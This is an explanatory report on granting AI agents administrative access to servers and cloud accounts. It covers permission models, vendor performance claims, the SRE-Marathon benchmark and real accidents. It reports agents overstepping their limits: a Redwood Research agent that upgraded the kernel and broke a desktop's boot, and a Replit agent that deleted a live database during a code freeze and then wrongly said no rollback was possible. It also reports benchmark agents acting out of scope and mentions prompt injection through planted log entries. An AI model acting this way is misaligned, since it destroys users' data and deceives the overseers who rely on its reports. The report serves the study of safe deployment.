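# Giving AI agents administrative access to computing infrastructure in stages

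## What does administrative access let an AI agent do?

Administrative access is the right to read, change or delete nearly everything in a computer system, including other users' access rights. Organisations have traditionally given it to a few system administrators and to programs those administrators wrote. Some now also give it, or a large part of it, to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop, in which it reads information, issues a command or calls a software tool, and receives the result.

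Computing infrastructure means the servers, networks, databases and cloud accounts on which other software runs. Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the job of keeping live services running, from noticing a fault to repairing it. Much of the job consists of reading logs and typing commands, and a language model can do both. Most organisations keep at least two versions of an important system: production, the live environment that serves users, and staging, a copy in which engineers try changes first. An agent's mistake that wastes an afternoon in staging can make the service unavailable to all its users in production.

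Many arrangements fall between no access and full access. In shadow operation, an agent sees live data and reports what it would do, but cannot act. Under supervised full access, the agent has administrative rights, while people monitor it, approve some operations and can withdraw those rights.

### Root, administrator roles and tokens

Linux, the operating system on most servers, has one account with unlimited rights, called root or the superuser. When an ordinary program tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks whether the program's account has permission. Programs that run as root bypass all such checks, according to the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* page. Linux developers have since divided root's power into about forty units, so that an administrator can give a program one unit without the rest. The units are uneven, and one of them, CAP_SYS_ADMIN,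 covers so many functions that the manual's notes for developers call it "the new root".

People usually run administrative commands by typing "sudo" in front of them rather than logging in as root. The system runs that one command as root if a policy file allows it. After someone enters their password, sudo by default accepts further commands from the same terminal for five minutes without asking for it again, so an agent that shares its operator's terminal may be able to use sudo too.

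Narrow sudo policies are also harder to write than they look. Anyone who may run arbitrary commands through sudo can open a root shell, a command line where sudo's policy no longer applies, and the Linux manual's *sudo(8)* page says there is no easy way to prevent this. The same page warns against letting users run, as root, any file that they can modify. An agent that may both edit a maintenance script and run it with sudo can use the script to run any command as root.

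Kubernetes, a widely used system that distributes programs over a group of machines (a cluster), gives each account its rights through roles. The highest role, cluster-admin, permits any action on any resource, according to the official guide, *Using RBAC Authorization*. The lower roles are admin, edit and view, which administrators usually confine to one namespace, a named section of the cluster. The edit role allows somewhat more than its name suggests. An account with this role cannot view or change roles, but it can read the passwords and keys stored in its namespace. It can also start programs under any service account there, which gives it whatever rights those accounts hold.

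At Amazon Web Services (AWS), the AdministratorAccess policy allows all actions on all services and resources in a customer's cloud account. A narrower policy, PowerUserAccess, excludes most management of identities and permissions. AWS warns customers that even ReadOnlyAccess lets its holder read the contents of stored files and database tables.

A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. Programs usually identify themselves with an API token, a string of characters sent with each request to another program's interface (its API). The receiving system generally checks only the token, so a person, a script and an agent that use the same token have the same rights.

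### The control plane and the services it runs

Cloud engineers distinguish between a service and the systems that manage it. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* describes the control plane as the interfaces customers use to create, inspect, update, delete and list resources, and the data plane as the part that does the service's work. Launching a virtual machine is a control-plane action, while the running machine is part of the data plane. Likewise, creating a storage bucket uses the control plane, and putting a file in it uses the data plane.

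*On building scalable control planes* (Van der Merwe, 2026) compares the control plane to a thermostat. It keeps a record of what should exist, repeatedly compares that record with what does exist, and corrects any differences. Van der Merwe's team at AWS insisted that machines already running must keep running whatever happens to the control plane. This rule protects customers when the control plane fails, but not when it correctly carries out a wrong instruction. If an agent with sufficient rights requests the deletion of a database, the control plane carries out the request like any other.

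Control-plane access can also include the power to change permissions. *Appendix A* of AWS's guidance on fault isolation lists creating a role, attaching a policy to it and changing a password as control-plane actions. An agent with root access to one server can control that server and anything the credentials stored on it give access to. An agent with full administrative access to the cloud account can delete the server, its disks and any backups kept in the same account, and can then create another administrator.

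### The agent loop, and where an agent's rights come from

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) adopt the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and describe the steps of the loop. An event, such as a user's message or a scheduled trigger, starts it. The runtime, an ordinary program around the model, assembles a text from the instructions, notes from earlier sessions and a description of each available tool. The model processes this text and generates more. If the output contains a tool call, such as a command to list the largest files in a directory, the runtime executes it and appends the result, and the model runs again on the longer text. The loop ends when the output marks the task as complete or the number of steps reaches a limit.

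The model has no access rights of its own. It outputs text, and the runtime acts on that text with the rights of whatever account the runtime uses. An agent can get those rights in three ways.

An administrator can create an account for the agent, as for any other program, and assign a role to that account. The agent's actions then appear in the logs under its own name, and the administrator can withdraw its rights without affecting anyone else.

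The agent can instead inherit the permissions of the person who starts it. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI do this by default, so whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Ring-0 by Default*). In the paper's tests, sub-agents, which an agent starts to work on parts of a task, also inherited their parent's permissions. If an administrator starts an agent this way, both the agent and its sub-agents have administrative access.

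An agent can also acquire rights that nobody decided to give it. Security engineers use the term ambient authority for the credentials, network access and operating-system rights that a program gets from the environment in which it runs. A typical example is a cloud key in an environment variable, a setting that every command started in that environment can read. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, built a small agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and ran it ten times, without protections, in a scenario designed around secrets in environment variables. The agent went beyond its task in all ten runs. This shows that the behaviour occurs easily, but ten runs of a purpose-built scenario cannot show how often it occurs in real work.

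Goel also describes a less obvious source of ambient authority, the pipeline that tests and deploys an organisation's code. An agent may run in a closed environment with no valuable credentials but still have permission to start this pipeline. The pipeline runs with production credentials, so an agent that can edit its scripts can use those credentials.

Designers can combine the agent's own account with its operator's permissions. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft in which each request carries both the agent's identity and a token from the person who delegated the task. The agent may do only what both its own permissions and that person's allow, subject to further limits that depend on the situation, such as "only during an active incident". This requires the person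 to have an active session, which is awkward when a fault occurs at night.

### Observe, propose, change, destroy

What an agent does with its rights falls into four kinds of operation.

An agent that observes a system reads from it without changing anything. Most of what it reads is telemetry, meaning the metrics, logs and request traces that a running system produces. Observation is still risky because configuration files and logs often contain passwords. Malik and colleagues add that an agent with an unrestricted right to query devices could map an organisation's entire network.

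When an agent proposes a change, it writes a command, a plan or an edited configuration file for someone else to carry out, so it does not need permission to alter the system. It may attach a dry run, which previews what the command would change without making the changes.

Changing the system means altering it in ways that people can undo with modest effort, such as restarting a service or editing a setting whose old value is on file. Returning the system to an earlier known state is called rollback.

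An agent's action is destructive if it removes data, service or the means of recovery in a way that nobody can easily reverse. Deleting the only copy of a database is destructive, and so is deleting a working database's backups.

Permission systems divide operations differently. AWS sorts actions into List, Read, Tagging, Write and Permissions management (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*), and deletions fall under Write together with harmless edits. The Kubernetes guide's example of the edit role likewise lists "delete" beside "create" and "update". A more precise list of verbs would only partly help, because the same command can be either a change or destruction. Deleting a virtual machine is a change if the machine holds no unique data and a replacement starts within a minute, but it is destruction if the machine's disk held the only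 copy of last month's orders. Changes to permissions are a special case because an administrator can reverse them in seconds, but until then they determine what every later operation can do.

### Why scripts earned broad access

Programs with administrative rights have run unattended for decades. Scheduled jobs rotate logs, renew certificates and delete old backups every night as root, and few people object. Malik and colleagues give three reasons for this trust. Such a program is deterministic, so the same inputs produce the same outputs. It is reviewable, because a colleague can read the code before it runs. It is bounded, because its possible paths are finite and engineers can test them.

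They exaggerate the merits of scripts somewhat. Hardly anyone tests every path of a maintenance script, and a clean-up job with an empty directory name can delete the wrong files every time it runs. But a reviewer can find the error in the script's text, and once someone fixes it, the script won't repeat it.

Identical requests to an agent can lead to different commands, because the model samples its output at random, because the text before the request differs slightly, or because the supplier has updated the model. A more basic problem is that no one can review the commands beforehand, because the agent generates them as it works. A reviewer can read the agent's instructions, but Pirch and colleagues point out that even a written "skill", a description of how to do a task, does not determine which tools the model will call. Text that the agent reads while working can also redirect it. If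 an attacker plants instructions in a log entry or an incident report, the model may follow them, an attack known as prompt injection.

An agent's actions can still be partly bounded, but the limits have to come from the account's permissions instead of the code. A script written only to compress logs can do nothing else, even as root, whereas an agent with the same account can attempt anything the account permits. The Microsoft agents regularly tried to call tools outside their assigned set, which Malik and colleagues attribute to capabilities the models had made up.

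The Microsoft system applies this conclusion strictly by letting its agents read production systems but not alter the core platform or network devices. When an agent identifies a repair, it hands the task to a playbook, a fixed workflow that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. Malik and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, report no unauthorised writes in eight months with more than 20 agents. This is evidence that the restriction worked, but little evidence of how the agents would behave with write access, which they did not have.

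### Worked example: freeing disk space on a database server

Least privilege is the rule that an account holds only the rights its present task needs. In practice, accounts hold far more. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, in which identities used 1 per cent of their permissions. In their own example, an assistant with a common type of GitHub token has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every code repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues of one repository, it needs only two read-only tools.

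Suppose an alarm reports that a database server's disk is 95 per cent full, and an operator asks an agent to free some space. The table compares what this routine task normally requires with the powers that the Linux manual lists for root.

| Area | What the task needs | What root confers | What lies in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Disk usage; names, sizes and dates of files; the database's report on its own size | Reading any file | Customer records, passwords, private keys |
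| Deleting | Old log files in one named directory | Deleting or overwriting any file | The live database, its recovery log, local backups |
| Running programs | At most, telling the logging service to reopen its files | Stopping any program and reading its memory | Halting the database; copying credentials out of memory |
| Storage | Nothing | Detaching disks, overriding quotas | Taking the data disk away from a running database |
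| Machine and network | Nothing | Rebooting, setting the clock, loading kernel code, changing the firewall | An outage, or a server that nobody can reach |
| Accounts | Nothing | Acting as any user, changing any file's owner | Actions under another person's name |
| Audit | Nothing | Switching off kernel auditing | The loss of the record of all the above |

The most likely accidents are errors in the task itself, such as deleting the wrong files to free disk space. On a database server, the largest files are usually the database's own, so an agent that sorted files by size and deleted from the top would destroy the data. An agent might also mistake the write-ahead log, which the database needs to recover after a crash, for an ordinary log file and delete it. An account that can delete files only in the directory of old logs prevents both mistakes. Deleting those logs can still do harm, since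 they might be the only evidence of a break-in.

A short list of permitted commands does not fully determine what an agent can do either. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which to set least privilege, and all five apply when an agent deletes files. The agent should see a deletion tool only if the task may call for one (tool) and use it only at the step that requires it (invocation). The path must lie in the right directory (argument). The model should receive file names and sizes, but not file contents (data). A sub-agent that measures disk usage should not receive the right to delete (delegation).

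The argument for broader rights is that the task may turn out to require them. The disk might be full because a second server has stopped copying the database, so the recovery log keeps growing. Deleting old logs then only delays the problem by an hour, and the real repair needs rights that the narrow account lacks. *Authorization Architectures* argues that agents need least privilege more than ordinary programs do, but that it is also harder to apply to them. Agents are useful because they can choose their own steps, so developers are tempted to grant broad credentials at the start. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that the scope of an agent's rights should adjust as the task evolves, with explicit authorisation for each extension.

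Developers who give in to the temptation create standing privilege, meaning rights that an account holds all the time rather than for a single task. In the Microsoft system, agents have standing rights only to read. Elevated rights to change configurations lapse after eight hours at most, and agents can use them only through a playbook. If the disk-space agent keeps root after the alarm has cleared, it will still have root whenever it later makes an error or follows a planted instruction.

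The damage such an error can do depends on the blast radius, which is everything that one action or credential can affect if used wrongly. Van der Merwe uses the term for hardware and software failures, explaining that AWS split each region into zones with separate control planes and databases so that one failure would affect fewer customers. The narrow account in the example has a blast radius of one directory of old logs, while root's covers the whole server and every system whose credentials are stored there. That includes the backups if the nightly backup job keeps its token on the server and the token permits deletion.

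## What is gained by letting agents administer systems, and how well do they do it?

In the disk-space example, the agent's narrow account prevents it from destroying the database, but also from restarting the failed copying that keeps filling the disk. Before giving it wider rights, an operator would want to know how much they would help. Companies that sell or use infrastructure agents have reported large gains, mostly from faster diagnosis. In 2026, university researchers tested ten methods under continuous heavy load and found that agents could often trace a fault to its source but almost never repaired it in time.

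### The case for access

Sellers most often promote these agents for their speed. An agent can start work within seconds of an alarm, while an engineer on call at night has to wake up and log in before reading the same logs. When AWS made its DevOps Agent generally available in March 2026, it promised that the agent would start investigating the moment an alert arrives, at any hour. Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, says on AWS's customer testimonials page that it saves the most time on overnight and high-severity incidents, up to 20 hours each.

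A related argument is that infrastructure keeps growing while the teams that run it stay the same size or shrink. Venkat Ramakrishnan, the president of NeuBird AI, made this argument in an interview for *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026). He said that some customers were receiving millions of alerts a day when they signed on, and that one ran a 900-person chat channel just to sort incidents. He has a commercial interest in the argument because NeuBird sells an agent of this kind, and the outlet's video studio was a paid media partner of the conference where he spoke.

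Agents could also take over repetitive work. *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) describes Microsoft engineers interrupting work on new features to sift through logs and answer alerts at night. One of them praised the company's agent for helping with quota requests, which staff had handled by hand.

Infrastructure work may suit agents better than most programming does. In *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) argue that its tasks are structured and repetitive, and that the results are easier to check than those of general code. Cloud providers also supply programmable interfaces and extensive documentation. Yang and colleagues also warn that the infrastructure is too critical for an operator to prompt a model and just hope it works.

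None of this yet shows that an agent needs write access, since a read-only agent might investigate and leave the repair to a person. The argument for write access is that the outage continues until someone makes the repair. If the agent finds the cause at 2:05 and the engineer opens the laptop at 2:40, users wait an extra 35 minutes. Some tasks also consist almost entirely of changes. Ramakrishnan gives the example of security patching. He says one of the world's largest technology companies used to need a week to roll out a patch, and that an agent can do it in seconds, subject to the customer's approvals.

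That last claim is hard to accept as stated. Nobody can read and approve a patch in seconds, so either automatic rules grant the approvals or the figure excludes them. Building and distributing new software also takes time, often several minutes per service, whether a person or an agent orders it. An agent might still cut a week to an hour, but most of that gain would come from removing the queues between people.

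### Figures from sellers and their customers

In its March announcement, AWS said that preview customers had reported cuts of up to 75 per cent in mean time to resolution (MTTR), the average time from the start of an incident to its end. They also reported that the agent identified the root cause correctly in 94 per cent of cases. The 75 per cent figure is the best result reported, and the announcement does not explain how the root causes were judged.

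| Organisation | Time before | Time with the agent | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Governors University | 2 hours | 28 minutes | One incident; the earlier time is an estimate |
| Zenchef (restaurant software) | 1 to 2 hours | 20 to 30 minutes | One investigation, without the repair; the earlier time is an estimate |
| Applied Data Finance (lending) | 9.07 hours | 3.25 hours | Average over infrastructure incidents |
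| Habby (games) | About 2 hours | 20 minutes | Average over incidents |
| Amazon Ads | Not stated | 33 per cent less | Tickets from nine teams |
| Azure App Service | 40.5 hours | 3 minutes | Average with people only, against time with the agent |

Vendors published all these figures, AWS the first five and Microsoft the last. Two of the customers, Amazon Ads and Azure App Service, are part of the companies selling the agents. None of the comparisons has a control group, so some of the improvement may come from better monitoring or documentation that teams introduced along with the agent. Vendors also seldom publicize customers who had disappointing results.

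The App Service figure would mean that the agent is about 800 times faster than humans, but AbdulAziz does not state whether the two times cover the same kinds of incident. The human average of 40.5 hours suggests that many incidents waited in a queue or needed long repairs, while an agent that finishes in three minutes is probably fixing faults that have a known remedy.

Microsoft's totals are also difficult to reconcile. *Reimagining AI Ops with Azure SRE Agent* (vyomnagrani, 2025), a November 2025 post on the company's blog, put the engineering time saved so far at over 20,000 hours. In March 2026 Microsoft claimed more than 20,000 hours every month, which would come to 180,000 over nine months. A few weeks later AbdulAziz gave a nine-month total of more than 50,000. The figures could be consistent if use grew steeply and the March figure described only the latest month, but Microsoft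 does not explain the discrepancy.

The count of incidents has a similar problem. The March announcement mentions more than 35,000 incidents "mitigated", and AbdulAziz gives the same number as "handled autonomously", although he also describes human approval checks. Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports that by August the agent had processed over 1.5 million incidents across more than 3,000 internal services and resolved "up to 50%" without human intervention. These numbers show that Microsoft uses the agent very widely, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it fixes something an engineer would otherwise have had to fix.

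Outside observers have raised questions about cost and responsibility. AWS charges for each second the agent works, and InfoQ (2026) quotes Corey Quinn, an economist who advises companies on cloud bills, joking that resolution times drop from hours to minutes while "invoices go from minutes to hours". InfoQ also found many developers on Reddit asking who would be accountable for the agent's actions.

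### How much of the gain needs write access?

AWS's agent first had documented write access on 25 August 2026, when AWS's *Document history* first lists a page on "directed actions", changes that the agent makes at an operator's request. As far as this record shows, the gains that AWS announced in March came from an agent that investigated and recommended while people made the repairs. Habby's account fits this, since the agent there sends its report to the engineers through their messaging tool. If the sellers' figures are roughly right, an agent that only advises can therefore deliver a good part of the benefit.

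At Amazon Ads, investigation time fell by 58 per cent but resolution time by only 33 per cent. Suppose an incident used to take 100 minutes, both percentages describe the same incidents, and the agent shortened only the investigation. The investigation must then have taken about 57 minutes, because 58 per cent of 57 is 33. With the agent it takes about 24 minutes, and the other 43 minutes are unchanged. On these assumptions, instant diagnosis would still leave about 43 minutes unless the repair also became faster.

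Write access could save at most those 43 minutes, and probably less, because some of that time is spent deciding whether a repair is safe, building and distributing software, and checking whether the service recovers. Amazon's advertising engineers seem to expect some benefit, because they have begun experimenting with additional agents that use the diagnosis to propose and ship fixes on their own.

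Diagnostic accuracy matters more once an agent is allowed to act on its diagnosis. Audible reports 84 per cent accuracy, so roughly one diagnosis in six is wrong. An engineer who reads a wrong diagnosis loses some time and may notice the error, but an agent with write access that acts on it changes a working part of the system during an outage and leaves the original fault in place.

AWS introduced write access with this risk in mind. Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* describes a hands-on test that month in which the agent repaired a faulty network route, but every write needed an operator's approval. The service also blocked a firewall change that was not on its list of supported operations. In December AWS added documentation for repair plans that the agent carries out one stage at a time. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils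 AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* reports that the product had become AWS Ops Agent by then. AWS's March figures and the Amazon Ads data from April and May predate these features.

### Tests with one fault at a time

Researchers began testing agents on infrastructure before these products matured. In 2025, Yang and colleagues built four prototypes, all using GPT-4-generation models, and gave them small tasks on virtual machines in Microsoft's cloud service. One prototype wrote Python, one typed commands, one edited configuration files that a tool uses to build the infrastructure, and one clicked through the web portal. The researchers ran each creation task eight times with different prompts.

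Of the four agents tested, the one that typed commands succeeded in every attempt to create machines, and the one that used the web portal succeeded in every attempt to monitor them. None succeeded in more than 67 per cent of attempts to update existing machines. The hardest update required an agent to save an image of a machine, destroy the machine and create a new one from the image. Three of the agents failed to save the image, which is needed to recover the machine after deletion. The models are obsolete, so the rates are of historical interest, but in these tests changing a system in use was harder than reading from it or adding to it.

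*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) groups the larger benchmarks that followed by what an agent can change. One group, which includes ORCA-bench (July 2026), presents a fixed incident through simulated tools or a recorded period, so an agent's repair cannot affect a live system. AIOpsLab (2025), ITBench (2025) and SREGym (2026) let an agent observe and alter a live cluster, with one fault per episode. The best agents on SREGym diagnosed up to 72.6 per cent of faults and repaired up to 78.5 per cent.

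Those rates are high, but Tian and colleagues argue that the test conditions make the work easier than it is in production. The researchers start from a clean system, introduce one fault, tell the agent there is an incident, and stop when it submits an answer. An engineer on call has to work out from a stream of alerts whether anything is wrong, may have several faults to deal with at once, and works on a system where earlier mistakes remain.

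### How SRE-Marathon works

SRE-Marathon, published in September 2026, puts an agent in charge of a running application for about 90 minutes. It uses three public demonstration applications: two online shops, with 11 and 20 services, and a train-ticket system with 41. Each consists of microservices, small programs that call one another, so a fault in one can produce symptoms in several others. Simulated customers send requests throughout.

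A program called the fault orchestrator introduces around sixty faults during the first hour, at a rate that rises fourfold, drawing them from a catalogue of 700. Some are direct disruptions, such as a network failure or an overloaded processor. Others are ordinary-looking code changes that pass the service's own tests, such as a price check that reads only the whole-number part of a price and so rejects anything below one dollar. On average about six faults are active at once, with a peak of 10 or 11. The orchestrator removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, whether or not the agent has repaired it.

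The agent receives no notice that a fault has begun. The benchmark starts the agent every two minutes, lets it run for up to 110 seconds, and provides the full history of alerts and a folder for its own notes. Alerts are often ambiguous because overlapping faults affect the same services. Depending on the application, 39, 47 or 76 per cent of alerts were compatible with more than one active fault.

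The agent has 19 tools. Ten are read-only and cover alerts, logs, metrics, request traces and source code, and one files the agent's reports. The other eight change the system, for example by restarting a service, returning it to its previous version, editing a setting, or patching and rebuilding its code. A policy layer between the agent and the system checks the target of every change, limits how many changes the agent can make each time it runs, and requires most changes to refer to an incident the agent has already reported. It also records any attempt to read a secret, delete the benchmark's section of the cluster, or edit the benchmark's rules, all of which are forbidden.

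Tian and colleagues compared ten methods. The simplest, Runbook, uses no language model and follows a fixed table of responses to each type of alert, such as returning a service to its previous version when errors rise. Keep-agent uses rules to group alerts into incidents, then has a model make one plan of diagnosis and repair each time the benchmark starts it. Others, such as ReAct, let the model choose every step. They also tested two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, without their usual command line, so that every action passed through the policy layer. They ran every method except Runbook with each of two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

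### The Marathon-Score

The score covers three stages of handling a fault. An agent correlates a fault when it links at least one of the fault's alerts to an incident it reports. It locates the fault when it names the exact service and the exact file, setting or other component responsible. It repairs the fault when its action restores the service and the service stays healthy, all before the orchestrator removes the fault.

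For each fault, let a, b and c equal 1 if the agent correlated, located and repaired it, and 0 otherwise. Let N be the number of faults, and let d equal 1 if the agent attempted any forbidden operation during the run. Then:

Marathon-Score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × (1/N) × the sum over all faults of (a + ab + abc)/3

Because of the products, a later stage earns credit only if the agent also completed the earlier ones. If an agent correlates 40 of a run's 60 faults, locates 20 of those 40, and repairs 1 of those 20, the sum is (40 + 20 + 1)/3, or 20.33. Dividing by 60 and multiplying by 100 gives a score of 33.9. A single attempt at a forbidden operation would halve the score to 16.9, even if the policy layer blocked the attempt.

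The formula weights diagnosis heavily. An agent that correlated and located every fault but repaired none would score 66.7 without needing write access.

### Results

Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 had the best score, 41.3, and Runbook came second with 33.5. In the table, the first number in each pair is for Kimi K2.5 and the second is for GPT-5.6 Luna. User harm is the volume of failed or slow requests as a percentage of the volume in a run where nobody intervened, so a value above 100 means users fared worse with the agent than without it.

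| Method | Score | Correlated (%) | Located (%) | Repaired (%) | User harm (%) | Actions out of scope (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | 41.3 / 31.3 | 78 / 66 | 49 / 31 | 1.7 / 1.7 | 92 / 85 | 1.4 / 0 |
| Runbook (no model) | 33.5 | 66 | 36 | 2.4 | 111 | 2.8 |
| ORBIT | 25.6 / 25.9 | 77 / 77 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 93 / 99 | No actions |
| ReAct | 25.4 / 16.3 | 69 / 42 | 8 / 13 | 0.6 / 0 | 87 / 101 | 21.7 / 34.9 |
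| RAG | 23.5 / 8.2 | 43 / 20 | 40 / 11 | 0 / 0 | 151 / 94 | 1.5 / 0 |
| OpsMem | 19.8 / 21.0 | 59 / 61 | 1 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 124 / 77 | 20.0 / 0 |
| COCA | 19.6 / 28.0 | 58 / 63 | 2 / 25 | 2.3 / 1.1 | 132 / 88 | 5.1 / 10.3 |
| Claude Code | 13.4 / 14.3 | 38 / 41 | 5 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 103 / 81 | 0 / 0 |
| Codex | 8.1 / 20.4 | 23 / 50 | 4 / 14 | 1.1 / 2.3 | 132 / 86 | 17.1 / 10.4 |
| OpenSRE | 3.7 / 8.3 | 9 / 22 | 20 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 93 | 0 / 15.8 |

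Runbook repaired the largest share of faults while they were active, at 2.4 per cent. In 57 runs with around sixty faults each, agents took only three faults through all three stages, and Keep-agent accounted for all of them.

Keep-agent and RAG give the model the same prompt, telemetry and plan format, but one groups the alerts with fixed rules and the other has the model group them. The score was 18 points higher with the rules on Kimi K2.5 and 23 points higher on GPT-5.6 Luna. This lends some support to the design at Microsoft that Malik and colleagues describe, in which agents diagnose faults and engineers' own playbooks carry out the changes.

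Five of the nine model-based methods left users worse off than no intervention when they ran on Kimi K2.5. RAG was the worst, with one and a half times as much harm. On GPT-5.6 Luna, only ReAct exceeded 100, the level of harm with no intervention, and it did so by less than one point. The measure is noisy. ORBIT never carried out a repair, so its values should have been 100, but they were 93 and 99. OpsMem on Kimi K2.5 reached 124 although it made only five changes in three runs. Small differences from 100 therefore mean little, and some of the larger ones may have causes other than the methods' changes.

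Agents sometimes acted on services outside the scope of the incident they gave as their reason for intervening. The share was highest for ReAct on GPT-5.6 Luna, at 34.9 per cent of its interventions. In production, each of these out-of-scope interventions would be an unnecessary change. The policy layer did not prevent them because it confined agents to the benchmark's resources, not to the services affected by a particular fault.

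No agent attempted a forbidden operation, but this is only somewhat reassuring, because none of the 19 tools performs one and the coding agents had no command line. An agent with root access on a real server has many more ways to do something forbidden.

### Why so few repairs succeeded

Most methods acted, and more than half of their actions reached a service with an active fault, but they usually applied the wrong remedy. With Kimi K2.5, 44 of ReAct's 46 actions targeted faults that were never repaired. Keep-agent, with the same model, located about a third of the faults but did nothing about the ones it found.

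Delay was another cause of failure. In one run, a new version of a service carried a faulty label and needed to be rolled back to the previous version. Claude Code identified the affected service but first tried two configuration changes that had no effect, then a patch that the policy layer rejected. It ordered the rollback two minutes before the orchestrator removed the fault, which was too late for the service to recover. Keep-agent faced the same type of fault in another application, rolled the service back within three minutes, and succeeded.

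As faults accumulated, the agents spent more of their effort writing reports. ReAct went from writing about 4 reports each time the benchmark started it to writing 36, while its readings of the system rose only from 9 to 14. By the last ten minutes, only two of the methods running on Kimi K2.5 still averaged at least one attempted change each time they were started.

The same ReAct agent did far better under lighter load. It repaired 50 per cent of faults in runs with five faults, 18.3 per cent in runs with ten, and 0.6 per cent in the marathon runs. The share of faults it correlated fell only from 80 to 69 per cent. Tian and colleagues caution that the short runs also differed in other ways. In particular, faults stayed open until the end, so the agent had more time for each. Load and time pressure together plainly matter, but the experiment cannot separate their effects.

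### Limits of the test

Neither model was the strongest of its time. Tian and colleagues chose inexpensive models because a real operations team must process many alerts a day, and they kept each run under $8. A run cost from $0.09 with the cheapest combination to $4.45 with the most expensive. The SREGym results suggest that stronger models might repair considerably more, although SREGym's agents face one fault at a time.

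The fault load was deliberately heavy. Few organisations see sixty faults in an hour, and the researchers state that they did not intend the load to be typical. The time limit was just as severe, giving an agent at most twelve minutes to notice, diagnose and repair a fault. AWS presents Western Governors University's 28 minutes and Habby's 20 minutes as successes, but both would have counted as failures here. The researchers did not compare the agents with human engineers, so the low repair rates do not show that people would have done better.

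Individual scores also depend on luck. When the researchers ran ReAct on one application with three different sequences of faults, it scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0. Each score in the table comes from one run per application, so a gap of a few points between two methods is not meaningful. The finding that agents repaired almost nothing is firmer, since it held for both models and every sequence. The scoring rules for locating a fault may understate the agents' diagnostic ability, because a correct diagnosis in unexpected words gets no credit.

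### Diagnosis without write access

An agent needs only read access to correlate and locate faults, and both the sellers and the benchmark provide better evidence for this work than for other tasks. Performance is still uneven. Keep-agent located about half of the faults on one model, and most other methods located fewer than one in six. But an engineer can check a diagnosis before acting on it, and a wrong diagnosis does not itself change the system.

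Only repair requires write access, and agents' success at it varies greatly with the conditions. In SREGym, agents at best repaired more than three quarters of single faults. In SRE-Marathon, they repaired half of the faults in the lightest runs and almost none under full load. The worst outages tend to resemble the heavy runs, with many alerts, several things broken at once and little time. An operator who grants write access to shorten such outages is therefore relying on agents in the conditions where they have performed worst.

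The case for using agents is stronger when there is a single, familiar fault with a known remedy. Engineers can often write that remedy as a playbook, and the agent then needs permission only to start it. Broad rights would help most with unfamiliar faults, where the agent has to devise the repair itself. The published deployment figures do not include how often it succeeds at this.

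## How have agents with broad access damaged systems by mistake?

The published deployment figures also don't include how often an agent with broad rights breaks something. Most public knowledge of such damage comes from accounts of individual accidents by people who lost data, companies with a product to defend, or journalists with anonymous sources. The accidents below happened during ordinary work and are a separate problem from the break-ins by agents under test.

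### An early case: the desktop that would not start

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, asked an agent to open a connection from his laptop to his desktop computer. He had written the agent in a few hundred lines of Python, which ran commands generated by Anthropic's model Claude. According to Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*, which quotes a report in The Register, Shlegeris had not given the desktop's network address, so the agent scanned the network until it found the machine. It needed no password because the laptop held a key. The account it reached could use sudo.

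Shlegeris expected the agent to stop there. Instead, it inspected the desktop, upgraded software including the Linux kernel, and edited the settings of the boot loader, the program that starts the operating system. After that, the machine would not start. Shlegeris had watched some of this and let the agent continue because he was amused.

One Slashdot reader wrote that the agent was instructed not to ask before installing software and to continue without the user wherever it could. The desktop's login message also showed that 227 updates were available. If the reader is right, the agent had general permission to install software, a message encouraging it to do so, and no instruction to stop once it had connected. The damage was limited to one researcher's own computer.

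### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a browser-based service on which people build software with an AI agent. On his ninth day of trying the service, software investor Jason Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted a live database. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and had told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission.

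The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. The agent still had permission to alter and delete the live data, so the freeze held only as long as the agent followed it. In response, Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, began automatically separating development databases from production ones. With that separation in place, the same command would have emptied a development copy instead of the live data.

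It is harder to establish why the agent ran the command. When Lemkin asked, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". A model generates such an explanation from the conversation so far, as it does any other text, and an accusing question makes a confession a likely reply. The explanation may restate the logged commands correctly, but it is weak evidence of what led to them. The agent also got a plain fact wrong when it told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He later reported that one had restored the data.

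### The AWS Cost Explorer outage, December 2025

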